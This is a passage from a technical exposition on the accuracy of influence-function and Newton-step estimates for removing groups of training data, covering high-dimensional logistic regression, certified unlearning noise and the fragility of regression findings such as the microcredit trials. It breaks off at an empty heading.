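The one-coefficient model also shows why the test loss behaves differently in the two directions. Suppose a test example has label +1 and input 4. Its loss is log(1 + exp(−4θ)), which is 0.69 at the fitted coefficient. Removing 25 training examples of either class has the following effects.

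| Label of the 25 removed | Quantity | Influence estimate | Newton step estimate | Removal effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | Coefficient | −0.50 | −0.67 | −0.69 |
| +1 | Test loss | +1.00 | +2.04 | +2.14 |
| −1 | Coefficient | +0.50 | +0.67 | +0.69 |
| −1 | Test loss | −1.00 | −0.63 | −0.63 |

The estimate for the coefficient is too small in both cases. The estimate for the test loss is less than half the true rise when removal hurts the prediction, but larger than the true fall when removal helps. A loss of 0.69 can't fall by 1, because it can't go below zero. A convex loss curves upwards, so rises are larger and falls are smaller than a straight line predicts. Removing data also reduces the curvature of the training loss, which makes both rises and falls larger. The two effects add up when removal raises the test loss and work against each other when removal lowers it.

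Koh and colleagues note that this does not affect the ranking for a two-class model. For a given test example, the loss rises or falls steadily with the prediction, so the estimates rank the groups equally well on both quantities. Estimating the new parameters first and then computing the loss at those parameters can reduce the error in size. In the example this gives +1.43 and −0.57, so both estimates are again too small. Rubinstein and Hopkins use this version in their 2025 experiments. It takes more computation than adding up single-example influences, and Koh and colleagues found that it did little to improve the self-loss estimates. For cross-validation they recommend the Newton step instead.

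Some uses of these estimates depend only on their order. Koh and Liang flipped the labels of a random tenth of 4,147 emails in a spam data set, then ranked the emails by how much they estimated that removing each one would change the loss on that same email. Checking and correcting emails in that order repaired the data faster than checking them at random or starting with those that had the highest training loss. Halving every estimate would not have changed the ranking. The order is also enough to decide which of several data sources to examine first.

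Other uses depend on the size of the estimated effect. In cross-validation, an estimate that is too small makes the model look better than it is. Machine unlearning requires the parameters that retraining without the deleted data would have produced. As Rubinstein and Hopkins explain, a method that certifies the deletion must add enough random noise to the model to hide the error in its estimate, so a larger possible error requires more noise.

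The direction of the error also depends on whether data are removed or added. Koh and colleagues note that influence estimates tend to overstate the effect of adding a group. In the one-coefficient model, adding 25 examples with the label +1 raises the coefficient by log(75/50) = 0.41, while the estimate is 0.5. The new examples add curvature to the loss, which limits how far the parameters move.

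### Splitting the error in two

Koh and colleagues use the Newton step to split the influence estimate's error into two parts. When 25 examples are removed from the one-coefficient model's training data, the influence estimate of the change in the coefficient is 0.193 too small. The difference between the influence estimate and the Newton step accounts for 0.167 of this, so most of the error comes from using the Hessian from before the removal. The other 0.026 is the difference between the Newton step and retraining.

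The real data sets showed the same pattern. Koh and colleagues computed the Newton step on four of them, and its estimates were close to the results of retraining, with somewhat larger errors on Diabetes. They left out MNIST because it would have taken too much computation.

Their Proposition 1 limits the distance between the Newton step and retraining. For a group of k examples, it is at most

n k² C_f C_H C_ℓ² / (σ_min + λ)³.

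Here C_f limits how fast the measured quantity changes with the parameters, C_H limits how fast an example's Hessian changes, and C_ℓ is the length of the largest gradient. The number σ_min is the smallest eigenvalue of the data's own Hessian, which is the curvature in the flattest direction.

For a fixed removal fraction α, more data doesn't necessarily tighten this limit. If σ_min + λ grows in proportion to n and equals cn, the limit is α²/c³ times the three constants, which doesn't depend on n. Dogfish has more features than examples, so the data provide no curvature in some directions. σ_min is therefore zero and c is λ/n, or 0.022, which makes 1/c³ about 94,000. This limit is too loose to explain why the Newton step did so well. Rubinstein and Hopkins later proved much tighter error rates that do explain its advantage over influence estimates.

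Proposition 2 describes the distance between the influence estimate and the Newton step. Let H include the penalty's curvature, let g(S) and H(S) be the group's gradient and Hessian, and let Δ be the shift in the parameters according to the Newton step. The difference is

∇fᵀ H^(−1/2) D H^(−1/2) g(S) + ½ Δᵀ(∇²f)Δ + a remainder,

where

D = (I − H^(−1/2) H(S) H^(−1/2))⁻¹ − I.

The remainder involves only third derivatives of f. The middle term comes from the curvature of f and is never negative for a test loss. This is why the estimates are reliably too small only when the loss rises.

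The matrix D describes the effect of the lost curvature. Each eigenvalue of H^(−1/2) H(S) H^(−1/2) is the share s of the total curvature that the group contributes along one direction. In least squares, these shares are the eigenvalues of P_SS, the matrix of leverages and cross-leverages. Along a direction with share s, the Newton step moves the parameters 1/(1 − s) times as far as the influence estimate, and D contains the excess, s/(1 − s). A random quarter of a large data set with few features contributes about a quarter of the curvature in every direction, so the Newton step is about 1.33 times the influence estimate. A group of similar examples may contribute little of the curvature in most directions and nearly all of it in a few.

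The penalty limits these shares because removing data does not reduce the penalty's curvature. If σ_max is the largest eigenvalue of the data's Hessian, no share can exceed σ_max/(σ_max + λ), and no direction is stretched by more than 1 + σ_max/λ.

Proposition 3 applies this to the self-loss. Apart from the remainder, the Newton step estimate is at least as large as the influence estimate and at most

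1 + 3σ_max/(2λ) + σ_max²/(2λ²)

times as large. The lower limit holds because f is now the loss of the removed group, so its gradient is g(S). The same vector then stands on both sides of D, and since D has no negative eigenvalues, the lost curvature can only increase the effect. Koh and colleagues use this to explain why influence functions tend to understate the error that leave-one-out cross-validation measures.

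These two limits confine the groups to a cone on a graph of estimates against effects. When σ_max is only ten times λ, the upper edge is 66 times the influence estimate. In the experiments λ was a small fraction of σ_max, so the cones were wide, but the plotted groups lay close to a single curve, with far less scatter than the theory allows.

For a test prediction, only a special case has a similar guarantee. Proposition 4 concerns a group of k identical copies of one example, in a two-class model whose loss is a function φ of yθᵀx. The Newton step estimate is then the influence estimate divided by

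1 − k φ″ xᵀH⁻¹x,

where φ″ is the second derivative of the loss at that example. For logistic regression φ″ is p(1 − p), so the subtracted term is the combined leverage of the k copies, with each one's curvature taken into account. In the one-coefficient model it is 25 × 0.25/25 = 0.25, and dividing the estimate of −0.5 by 0.75 gives the Newton estimate of −0.67. The influence estimate always has the right sign here and is never larger than the Newton estimate, but it may be smaller by a factor of up to 1 + σ_max/λ.

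A stronger penalty brings the two estimates closer together by reducing every group's share of the curvature. To test this, Koh and colleagues retrained models with a range of penalties on Diabetes, Enron, Dogfish and a tenth of MNIST. The errors fell as the penalty increased, and the rank correlation generally rose.

### Two data sets that break the pattern

Koh and colleagues also constructed data on which influence estimates and the Newton step disagree about the signs or order of effects. In their first example, a group supplies different shares of the curvature in different directions. Suppose that H is the identity matrix in the chosen coordinates, that the group supplies a tenth of the curvature along one axis and nine-tenths along the other, and that the influence estimate moves the parameters by 1 along each. The Newton step moves them by 1.11 and 10, a different direction. For a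 test input of (2, −1), the influence estimate of the change in the prediction is +1, while the Newton estimate is −7.8. Whenever the two shifts point in different directions, any chosen pair of estimates can be produced by some test input.

To produce this effect, they drew 60 points from each of two overlapping normal distributions in 60 dimensions and used a very weak penalty, λ = 0.001. They selected the 120 pairs of training points whose two estimated shifts differed most in direction, then solved for a test input that made the two sets of estimates as nearly uncorrelated as possible. Some pairs had estimates of opposite sign. Each pair is less than 2% of the data, so this failure can happen even when little data is removed. With only two examples per dimension, a single example can supply a large share of the curvature in its own direction. But they chose the pairs and the test input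 deliberately, so the example does not show how often the failure happens.

In the other data set, the influence estimates all have the right sign but rank some groups in the wrong order. The data set has two inputs and four distinct points, each repeated many times, with two points of opposite classes on each axis. Koh and colleagues removed different numbers of copies of one point at a time, so Proposition 4 applies and the influence estimate is never larger than the Newton estimate. Because the axes are perpendicular, removing data on one axis does not affect the curvature along the other. They chose each point's distance from the origin so that the scaling factor was large on one axis and close to 1 on the other. As a result, the groups fall on two separate lines when their influence estimates are plotted against their Newton estimates. Two groups with the same influence estimate can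 have very different effects, and a group with a small estimate can have a larger effect than one with a large estimate.

This second failure can occur without an adversarially chosen test input. It arises when some groups, like the masked pair in least squares, contain nearly all the data in their own direction, while removing other groups leaves plenty of data in theirs.

### Labelling functions and crowdworkers

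In practice, groups come from how people collected the data, so Koh and colleagues also tested two natural groupings. The labels in CDR come from 28 labelling functions, short programs that either label a text or skip it. Each function's group consists of the texts it labelled. If several functions labelled the same text, each of their groups received a copy with a proportionally smaller weight. The estimated effects of removing these groups on the total test loss had a rank correlation of 1 with the effects measured by retraining.

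They then used the estimates to ask what makes a labelling function influential. A function's influence rose with the number of texts it labelled, but not with its accuracy. This is partly because each function can give only one of the two labels. Removing a function that covers many texts changes the balance between the classes, which helps the model on one class and harms it on the other. The same imbalance may have made these groups easy to rank.

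The second grouping comes from MultiNLI, a set of 392,702 sentence pairs. The task is to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Crowdworkers wrote the second sentences, and the pairs from each of the 380 workers form a group. Koh and colleagues left MultiNLI out of the main experiment because retraining on so much data is slow, but they did retrain once for each worker, with that worker's pairs removed. The rank correlations were 0.77 to 0.86, the lowest in the study. The model was also the least accurate, at 50.4% on a three-way choice.

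The number of sentences a worker wrote did not predict that worker's influence, even though one person wrote 35,000, about 9% of the data. Many workers' sentences improved the model on some genres of text, such as fiction, and made it worse on others, such as travel writing. A correlation of about 0.8 is high enough to find workers whose contributions deserve a closer look, but not to reliably rank two workers with similar estimates.

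Koh and colleagues left open why influence estimates rank groups so well on real data when the theory doesn't require it. They did not know how far the result depends on the model, the data sets or the choice of groups, or whether it would hold for neural networks. Because the Newton step is accurate, the explanation lies mostly in the curvature lost when each group is removed. The ranking holds if removing groups of similar size removes similar shares of the curvature in the directions that matter for the prediction. The second constructed data set violates this condition.

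The 2026 experiment on Dogfish offers some support. Choi and colleagues kept the direction of each influence estimate and changed only its length, using the curvature that remained after the removal. They scored the predictions by R², which is 1 when the predicted values are exactly right. This correction raised the median R² to 0.891. Splitting each group into two clusters and scaling each cluster's contribution separately, which also allows the direction to change, raised it to 0.945. For these groups, then, most of the estimates' error was in their length. But Choi and colleagues drew the groups at random, and random groups are the least likely to remove most of the curvature in any one direction.

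## Convex models with many parameters relative to the data

A common way to classify images or text is to fit a logistic regression to the hundreds or thousands of features that a large pretrained network computes from them. The training set may not have many more examples than features. The Dogfish dataset, for instance, has 2,048 features and 1,800 photographs. In such a model, the influence estimate can be far too small even for a single example, because that example may supply much of the curvature in its own direction.

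### Leverage in high dimensions

In least squares with d parameters and n training examples, the average leverage is d/n. With 500 parameters and 1,000 examples, the average is 0.5, and the influence estimate for an example with that leverage is half the effect of removing it.

To see where the ratio d/n comes from, suppose the features are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. The squared length of an input is then about d, so one example adds about d units of curvature along its own direction. All n examples together add about n units in every direction, so the example's share is about d/n.

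Two different inputs are nearly perpendicular when d is large. Their inner product is typically about √d, compared with d for an input with itself, so their cross-leverage is about √d/n, or 0.02 when n = 1,000 and d = 500. Removing one example therefore changes the prediction for that example considerably but hardly affects the others.

In logistic regression, an example's curvature also contains the factor pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), so its leverage is hᵢ = pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)xᵢᵀH⁻¹xᵢ, where H includes the penalty. The penalty keeps every leverage below 1 even when d exceeds n.

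### Rescaled influence

If leverages are large and cross-leverages small, it makes sense to correct for the former and ignore the latter. Rubinstein and Hopkins do this in their 2025 paper. Rescaled influence adds up the Newton step estimates for removing each member of the group on its own, which gives the new parameters as

θ̂ + Σ (H − Hᵢ)⁻¹gᵢ,

where Hᵢ is the Hessian of example i and the sum runs over the group. For logistic regression, the Sherman–Morrison identity simplifies this to

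θ̂ + Σ H⁻¹gᵢ / (1 − hᵢ).

Each term depends only on one example and the model trained on all the data, so the estimates remain additive. The group of k examples with the largest estimated effect therefore consists of the k examples with the largest individual estimates. The method still needs only one inverse Hessian. Each leverage takes one more matrix-vector product, and the extra running time was negligible in all of Rubinstein and Hopkins's experiments. The same shortcut works whenever each example's Hessian has low rank. Otherwise, each example may need its own inversion.

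Rubinstein and Hopkins also prove a limit on how far rescaled influence can be from the Newton step. For a group of k examples, the two estimates of the change in f, taking f as linear, differ by at most

k² η (1 + 2C_R)(ε + C_R C_ℓ δ).

C_R is an upper bound on 1/(1 − hᵢ), and C_ℓ bounds the size of a single gradient relative to the curvature. The other three constants bound overlaps: δ between the Hessians of two examples, ε between one example's Hessian and another's gradient, and η between an example's Hessian and the gradient of f. The result requires k ≤ 1/(2δC_R). It allows d ≥ n, provided that no single example supplies nearly all the curvature in any direction.

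They work out informally that, for least squares with Gaussian features and n somewhat larger than d, this implies that rescaled influence is close to the Newton step, relative to the largest effects, as long as k is well below n/√d. With n = 10,000 and d = 2,500, n/√d is 200 examples. In the same setting, the guarantee that Giordano and colleagues proved for influence estimates in 2018 requires k below about n/d², which is less than one example for these values of n and d.

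### Experiments on image, text and audio data

Rubinstein and Hopkins compared the estimates with the results of retraining on six two-class problems. A frozen pretrained network supplied the features for all of them except Enron, which used word counts.

| Data set | Task | d | n | d/n | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESC-50 | Natural or artificial sound? | 512 | 1,600 | 0.32 | 83.0% |
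| CatDog | Cat or dog? | 2,048 | 9,600 | 0.21 | 80.9% |
| AutoTruck | Car or truck? | 2,048 | 9,600 | 0.21 | 92.7% |
| Dogfish | Dog or fish? | 2,048 | 1,800 | 1.14 | 98.3% |
| Enron | Spam or not? | 3,294 | 4,137 | 0.80 | 96.1% |
| IMDB | Positive or negative film review? | 512 | 40,000 | 0.013 | 87.7% |

They adapted the design of Koh and colleagues but removed less data, from 0.1% to 5% of the training set. They used 40 group sizes for each selection method. Some groups were random, and others contained examples with similar values of one feature or with inputs close to one another. To form each remaining group of k examples, they randomly chose half of the 2k examples with the largest positive or negative influence on the test loss or test predictions. They then retrained the model without each group and measured the changes in test predictions, test loss and self-loss.

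On the first five data sets, rescaled influence mostly agreed with both the Newton step and retraining, while the influence estimates were usually too small. The agreement was weaker on ESC-50. On CatDog, the influence estimates also put the groups in the wrong order, because the relation between estimate and effect depended on how the groups were chosen, but rescaled influence remained accurate.

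These results suggest why influence estimates rank groups so well, a question Koh and colleagues left open. If most examples have similar leverages, dividing by 1 − hᵢ multiplies all the estimates by nearly the same factor and leaves their order unchanged.

Rubinstein and Hopkins drew random subsets of IMDB to vary the ratio of examples (n) to parameters (d). With many more examples than parameters, the influence estimates and rescaled influence were nearly the same. As n fell, the influence estimates became much less accurate, while rescaled influence stayed fairly close to retraining, with visible errors at the smallest sizes. On Dogfish, they varied the penalty instead, and the influence estimates became accurate only when it was strong. Both experiments measured self-loss, which probably shows the largest differences because it depends on how far the model moves in the removed examples'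 own directions.

In the last experiment, Rubinstein and Hopkins gave a test image from AutoTruck the wrong label, added it to the training set and trained the model. They then estimated how much removing the image would change the model's score for it. The influence estimates tended to be too small, so someone searching for harmful examples by influence could overlook the mislabeled image, much as they could overlook a distant point in least squares. Rescaled influence came much closer to the true effect. For a single example, it is the same as the Newton step, so this experiment tests the correction for leverage but not the summing of estimates across examples. Rubinstein and Hopkins don't expect the method to be a secure defence against data poisoning in general.

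### Error rates for logistic regression

Rubinstein and Hopkins (2026) analyse how the errors grow with n, d and k in logistic regression on n examples whose d features are independent standard normal variables. They assume that k and d are both far below √n, and that the length of the best parameter vector for the whole population doesn't grow with n or d. They don't assume that the labels follow a logistic model. They prove that the errors in the parameters have the following sizes.

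| Distance | Average over random groups | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Newton step to retraining | kd/n² | (k² + kd)/n² |
| Influence estimate to Newton step | (k + d)√(kd)/n² | (k² + √k · d^(3/2))/n² |

These rates omit constants and powers of log n. They are both upper and lower bounds, so they describe how large the errors are, not just how large they could be. When d is much larger than k, the Newton step is much closer to retraining than the influence estimate is, both for random groups and in the worst case. When k is much larger than d, the Newton step is still closer to retraining for random groups, but in the worst case both distances are about k²/n².

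The assumption that d is far below √n excludes most of the models in the 2025 experiments. Rubinstein and Hopkins made this assumption to simplify the proof, and they conjecture that the rates for random groups hold until k or d reaches some fixed fraction of n. For worst-case groups, they expect the Newton step to have an additional error of k²d^(3/2)/n³. In their simulation with n = 65,536 and d = 512, where d is twice √n, the Newton step was still substantially more accurate than the influence estimate. The same was true on IMDB.

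### Why earlier bounds were too loose

Earlier proofs, including that of Koh and colleagues, bound the Newton step's error in two stages. They first show that the gradient remaining after the step is at most proportional to the square of the step's length. They then bound the distance from the minimum by dividing this gradient by the loss's smallest curvature anywhere. The step's length is itself a gradient divided by a curvature, so the final bound has the cube of the smallest curvature in its denominator.

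In logistic regression this smallest curvature is zero without a penalty, because p(1 − p) shrinks towards zero as the parameters grow. With a penalty of strength μ = λ/n per example, the earlier bounds are at least k²d/(n²μ³). The penalty that gives the best predictions is about μ = d/n, and the bound then becomes k²n/d², which grows with n. For n = 1,000,000, d = 100 and k = 10 it is 10,000, while the actual rate kd/n² is one billionth.

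Some earlier versions require strong curvature only near the retrained model or on the way to it. Checking this condition requires knowing roughly where the retrained model is, which is what the method is supposed to estimate.

Rubinstein and Hopkins's theorem uses the curvature around the point where the Newton step lands. Suppose the gradient of the remaining loss at that point has length at most C_h, and the curvature within a distance r of it is at least 1/C_op in every direction. Along any straight line away from the point, the slope starts no lower than −C_h and rises by at least 1/C_op per unit of distance, so the loss is increasing beyond a distance of C_h C_op. If C_h C_op is less than r, the loss therefore has a minimum within C_h C_op of the point. For a convex loss, this minimum is the retrained model. To find C_h, one needs to know only how much the Hessian's effect in the direction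 of the step changes along the step.

For example, in the one-coefficient model from the previous section, removing 25 of the 50 examples labeled +1 and taking a Newton step moves the coefficient from 0 to an estimate of −0.667. The Hessian of the remaining 75 examples falls from 18.75 to 16.81 between those two points, so C_h can be (18.75 − 16.81) × 0.667 = 1.29. Within r = 0.1 of the estimate, the Hessian is at least 16.24. By the theorem, the retrained coefficient is therefore within 1.29/16.24 = 0.08 of the estimate, and the true error is 0.026. The earlier bounds give no limit here because the model has no penalty.

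### Relative errors

An error in the parameters is hard to interpret without knowing the size of the removal effect. In the Gaussian model, each gradient has a length of about √d. The gradients in a random group point in unrelated directions, so k of them add up to a vector of length √(kd), instead of the k√d they would reach if they all pointed the same way. Dividing by the curvature, which is about n, gives a removal effect of √(kd)/n.

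Rubinstein and Hopkins state their rates as absolute errors. Dividing those rates by the removal effect, which their paper doesn't do, gives a relative error of about (k + d)/n for the influence estimate and √(kd)/n for the Newton step. The Newton step's relative error equals the removal effect because its absolute error is proportional to the square of the distance moved.

The two parts of (k + d)/n have different causes. The influence estimate differs from the Newton step by (H − H(S))⁻¹ multiplied by

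H(S)H⁻¹g(S) = Σ hᵢgᵢ + Σ HⱼH⁻¹gᵢ,

where the last sum runs over pairs of different examples in the group. The first sum contains each example's effect on itself. Since the leverages are about d/n, it is about d/n times the group's gradient. The second sum contains the effects of the other removed examples. Together, the Hessians of a random group are on average k/n of the total, so this sum is about k/n times the group's gradient, plus random variation. The term d/n therefore comes from leverage, and k/n from the share of the data that has gone, as with the mean of ten numbers.

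### Doubly rescaled influence

Rescaled influence corrects for leverage but not for the lost share of the data. Rubinstein and Hopkins add that correction by multiplying the whole sum by n/(n − k):

θ̂ + (n/(n − k)) Σ (H − Hᵢ)⁻¹gᵢ.

They call this doubly rescaled influence. The extra factor depends only on the size of the group, so one can still add up single-example estimates and rank groups of equal size by their sums. For random groups, doubly rescaled influence differs from the Newton step by at most about kd/n², which is no larger than the Newton step's own error. In the simulation and on IMDB, it was substantially more accurate than rescaled influence, especially when they removed many examples.

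For n = 1,000,000, d = 100 and k = 10, the removal effect is about √1,000/1,000,000, or 0.00003. The relative errors, given in the first column below, are so small that the influence estimate would be accurate enough for almost any purpose. The other two columns use smaller data sets, which fall outside the theorem's assumptions, so they rely on the conjecture about larger k and d.

| Estimate | Relative error | n = 1,000,000, d = 100, k = 10 | n = 10,000, d = 2,000, k = 100 | n = 10,000, d = 20, k = 1,000 |
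|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence | (k + d)/n | 0.011% | 21% | 10% |
| Rescaled influence | (k + √(kd))/n | 0.004% | 5% | 11% |
| Doubly rescaled influence | √(kd)/n | 0.003% | 4% | 1% |
| Newton step | √(kd)/n | 0.003% | 4% | 1% |

These figures leave out constants and logarithms, so they show only orders of magnitude, and the difference between 10% and 11% in the last column is not meaningful. But they do show which correction matters. With 2,000 parameters and 100 removals, correcting for leverage removes most of the error. With 20 parameters and 1,000 removals, it makes no real difference, and the factor n/(n − k) accounts for nearly all of the correction.

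The second correction assumes that the group resembles a random sample. Suppose a regression fits a separate average for each of many schools with ten pupils each, and we remove one pupil from every school. The cross-leverages are zero, so rescaled influence is exact. But the group is a tenth of the data, so multiplying by n/(n − k) makes the estimate 11% too large. For the masked pair in the least squares example, doubly rescaled influence gives −0.33, but the true effect is −0.9. Rubinstein and Hopkins's worst-case upper limit on the distance from the Newton step is (k² + kd)/n² for both versions.

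### Noise in certified deletion

In machine unlearning, for example, a loose bound does harm even if the estimate is accurate. *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models* (Guo, Goldstein and colleagues, 2019) compares a procedure that deletes an example from a trained model with one that retrains without it. Both procedures involve randomness. The deletion is certified at level ε if, for every set of possible models, the probabilities that the two procedures produce a model in that set differ by a factor of at most e^ε.

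Being close to the retrained parameters isn't enough to meet this standard. Suppose only one training example has a nonzero value for some feature. If the model is trained with a penalty, retraining without that example sets the feature's coefficient to zero. Even a tiny coefficient left after an approximate deletion would reveal that the example had been in the data.

Guo and colleagues delete an example from a linear model, such as a logistic regression, by taking one Newton step. Unless the step lands exactly on the new minimum, the loss on the remaining examples has a small gradient there, which could reveal something about the deleted example. To hide this gradient, they add a random linear term to the loss when they first train the model. The size of this noise is proportional to an upper bound on the gradient, so a loose bound makes the model less accurate even if the actual gradient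 is tiny. Least squares needs no noise because the Newton step is exact.

For logistic regression with input vectors of norm at most 1, Guo and colleagues' general bound on the leftover gradient is 1/(μ²(n − 1)). With a million examples and μ = 0.0001, the penalty that Koh and colleagues used for CDR, this is 100. The gradient before the Newton step is at most 2 here, so the bound is useless even though the step may be very accurate. Guo and colleagues therefore derive a second bound from the actual data and the actual step, which is much tighter in practice. The general bound grows in proportion to the number of successive deletions. Since they choose the noise at training time, a looser bound allows fewer deletions before the guarantee stops holding.

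Sekhari and colleagues (2021) studied how many examples a model can unlearn without losing accuracy. Huang and Canonne (2023) call this number the deletion capacity in *Tight Bounds for Machine Unlearning via Differential Privacy*. According to Rubinstein and Hopkins, the noise in Sekhari and colleagues' method grows as 1/μ³, so halving the penalty multiplies the noise by eight. In high dimensions, the Newton step's actual error can also be too large to hide with a small amount of noise. *Certified Data Removal Under High-dimensional Settings* (2025) concludes that even a single deletion then requires at least two Newton steps before adding noise to keep the model's predictions accurate.

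Rubinstein and Hopkins hope that their sharper bounds will reduce the noise such methods need. The Gaussian rates can't certify a deletion by themselves, since real features aren't Gaussian and the people who ask for deletion aren't a random sample. The local theorem is more promising because its conditions concern only the remaining data, the current model and the Newton step, which are all available without retraining.

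## Removing the few observations that most support a finding

Many studies in economics and medicine draw their conclusions from the sign of one regression coefficient, which shows, for example, whether a programme raised or lowered incomes. Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2020), in *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, asked whether removing a very small share of the data, such as 1% or 0.1%, could reverse such a conclusion. Surveys always miss some people, and policymakers apply findings to populations that differ a little from the one studied, so a result that depends on a handful of households may not hold more widely.

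Answering the question requires finding the group of at most k observations whose removal changes the result most in a given direction. Trying every group is impractical. With 400 observations and k = 4, there are more than a billion groups, so the search would take over 33 years at one second per analysis.

### Estimate, sort, drop, refit

Broderick and colleagues compute an influence estimate for each observation, sort the estimates, and add them up from the top until the total is large enough to reverse the conclusion. Because influence estimates are additive, this finds the group with the largest estimated effect. They then drop that group and rerun the analysis. The method applies to any estimator that solves a smooth equation, such as one setting a gradient to zero, which includes least squares and most maximum likelihood models.

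The quantity f depends on the conclusion at stake, but in each case it has to fall below zero for the conclusion to change. If the aim is to reverse the sign of a positive coefficient, f is the coefficient itself. Researchers conventionally call a coefficient statistically significant when it lies more than 1.96 standard errors from zero, where the standard error measures how much the estimate would vary from one random sample to another. If the aim is to make a significant positive result insignificant, f is the coefficient minus 1.96 standard errors. If the aim is to produce a significant negative result, f is the coefficient plus 1.96 standard errors. In these two cases the influence estimate also includes the derivative of the standard error, because the standard error changes with the weights.

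### Seven microcredit trials

Broderick and colleagues applied the method to seven randomized trials of microcredit (small loans to poor households). In each trial, they regressed household profit on whether the household had received better access to credit. None of the original estimates was statistically significant, so "change significance" in the table means making the result significant without changing its sign. The sample sizes other than Mexico's are calculated from the percentages that Broderick and colleagues report.

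| Country | Households | Estimate (standard error) | Dropped to change sign | Dropped to change significance | Dropped for a significant opposite result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mexico | 16,561 | −4.5 (5.9) | 1 | 14 | 15 |
| India | about 6,800 | 16.7 (11.8) | 6 | 1 | 32 |
| Morocco | about 5,500 | 17.5 (11.4) | 11 | 2 | 30 |
| Ethiopia | about 3,100 | 7.3 (7.9) | 1 | 45 | 66 |
| Bosnia | about 1,200 | 37.5 (19.8) | 14 | 1 | 40 |
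| Philippines | about 1,100 | 66.6 (78.1) | 9 | 4 | 58 |
| Mongolia | about 960 | −0.34 (0.22) | 16 | 2 | 38 |

Every refit produced the predicted reversal. In Mexico, the largest trial, one household had an influence estimate of 4.95, and dropping it moved the estimated effect from −4.55 to +0.40 dollars per fortnight. Dropping 15 households, less than 0.1% of the sample, moved the estimate to +7.03 with a standard error of 2.55, which a reader would take as good evidence that microcredit raises profits.

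These regressions are an easy case for influence estimates. The coefficient is the difference between the averages of the treatment and control groups, so all households in the same group have equal leverage, and the estimated effect of removing 15 out of several thousand has almost no error. Sorting by estimated influence also ranks the households within each group correctly. The successful refits therefore don't show how well the method works in a regression where leverage varies widely.

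### Signal, noise and outliers

The sum of the squared influence estimates for a coefficient is the square of its robust standard error, a version that doesn't assume equally noisy observations. One can therefore express the effect of dropping a group in standard errors. If the group is the fraction α of the n observations with the largest estimates, the predicted change is

T_α √n standard errors,

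where T_α adds up the group's influence estimates, each divided by the root mean square of all n, and divides the total by n. Broderick and colleagues call T_α the shape and show that it never exceeds √(α(1 − α)). It follows that dropping k observations can shift the estimate by at most √k standard errors, according to the influence estimates. A single observation can account for one standard error at most.

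Because of the factor √n, a large sample does not protect a finding from such removals. For normally distributed influence estimates and α = 1%, T_α is about 0.027. Removing the 1% of observations that most support the finding then moves the coefficient by less than one standard error when n is 1,000, by 3.4 when n is 16,561 and by 27 when n is a million. In a trial with two equal groups and normally distributed outcomes, the estimated effect moves by about 0.05 standard deviations of the outcome, whatever the sample size. In a trial of 100,000 people, an estimated effect of that size would be about eight standard errors from zero, yet dropping 1% of the participants could reduce it to zero.

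Whether removing a few observations can reverse a conclusion depends on the signal-to-noise ratio, which is the change needed to reverse the conclusion divided by the product of the standard error and √n. Collecting more data of the same kind shrinks the standard error but does not change this ratio. A finding of "no significant effect" is therefore always fragile in a large enough sample, because the change needed to make it significant shrinks towards zero, while the change that removing a fixed share of the data can produce does not.

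Broderick and colleagues argue that outliers aren't the main cause of this fragility. They analysed a study of cash transfers in Mexico that had already excluded households with very high consumption. That trimming affected only the non-poor households, yet the estimates for these households remained fragile. In the last period, dropping three of about 4,300 made the effect insignificant, and dropping 30 reversed its sign. Reversing the sign for the poor households required dropping 697 of about 10,500. Another example is a lottery for public health insurance in Oregon, where several outcomes were yes-or-no answers, which can't take extreme values. Dropping about 0.5% of respondents reversed the sign of most of the health effects, although survey weights gave some respondents more influence than others.

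They also point out that for a fixed noise level and α = 1%, very heavy tails make T_α smaller, so outliers matter mainly by raising the noise. This doesn't hold when only one or two observations are removed. Removing the Mexican household cut the standard error from 5.9 to 3.2, which means the household accounts for about 70% of the squared standard error. Its removal also moved the estimate by 0.84 standard errors, whereas removing the most extreme of 16,561 normally distributed observations would move it by about 0.03. Outliers therefore explain the one-household reversals in Mexico and Ethiopia, but reversals that require removing 1% of the data can happen without them.

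A result can be fragile in this sense and still be correct. Random sampling would almost never omit exactly the observations that most support a finding. Broderick and colleagues suggest treating fragile results as less likely to apply to somewhat different populations, rather than discarding them.

### Why a chosen group is a harder test than a random one

In a random group, most of the individual influences cancel. With 10,000 observations and normally distributed influences, removing a random 1% typically moves the coefficient by 0.1 standard errors, while removing the most influential 1% moves it by 2.7. The parameters move much further when the most influential observations are removed, so any nonlinearity in how they change between the full and reduced data has more effect. Consistent with this, Rubinstein and Hopkins found larger error rates in logistic regression for the worst group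 than for the average one.

The observations chosen for removal also tend to resemble each other. In least squares, an observation has a large estimated influence on a coefficient when it has both an unusual input and a large residual. Observations with similar unusual inputs can mask each other.

Finally, the search has to pick out one particular group from an enormous number. Koh and colleagues found a high correlation between estimates and removal effects over a few hundred groups, but that doesn't guarantee the search will find the right one. If the estimate for the most damaging group is far too small, sorting misses it and nobody refits the model without it.

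### What a refit proves

If refitting without the k selected observations reverses the conclusion, then k is an upper limit on the number of removals needed to reverse it, even if the influence estimates were inaccurate. The refit also gives a lower limit on the worst-case damage from removing k observations, because the most damaging group of that size must do at least as much damage as the one removed.

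Refitting also checks the influence estimates, which are sometimes wrong. For the non-poor households in one period of the cash transfer study, dropping 53 observations was predicted to produce a significant negative effect. The refit gave −11.7 with a standard error of 7.1, which has the predicted sign but is not significant. A more serious failure occurred in a hierarchical model of all seven microcredit trials. The model estimated the logarithm of the spread in treatment effects between countries at −2.31. The influence estimates predicted that dropping a chosen 0.5% of the data would lower this to −4.07, but refitting raised it to −0.15. The spread was already close to zero, its smallest possible value, and the model's response to the weights there was strongly nonlinear.

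Finding no damaging group is much weaker evidence than finding one. Sometimes all the influence estimates in the right direction add up to less than the change needed. Broderick and colleagues take this to mean that no small group suffices, since the linear approximation would have found one. *Could dropping a few cells change the takeaways from differential expression?* (2023), which applies the same metric to comparisons of gene activity, takes a similar position. It acknowledges that the approximation breaks down for large groups, but adds that an analyst needn't worry about a result that takes so many removals to change. Both arguments assume that the estimates are accurate for every small group, and one observation with high leverage is enough to make that assumption false.

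### Where sorting fails

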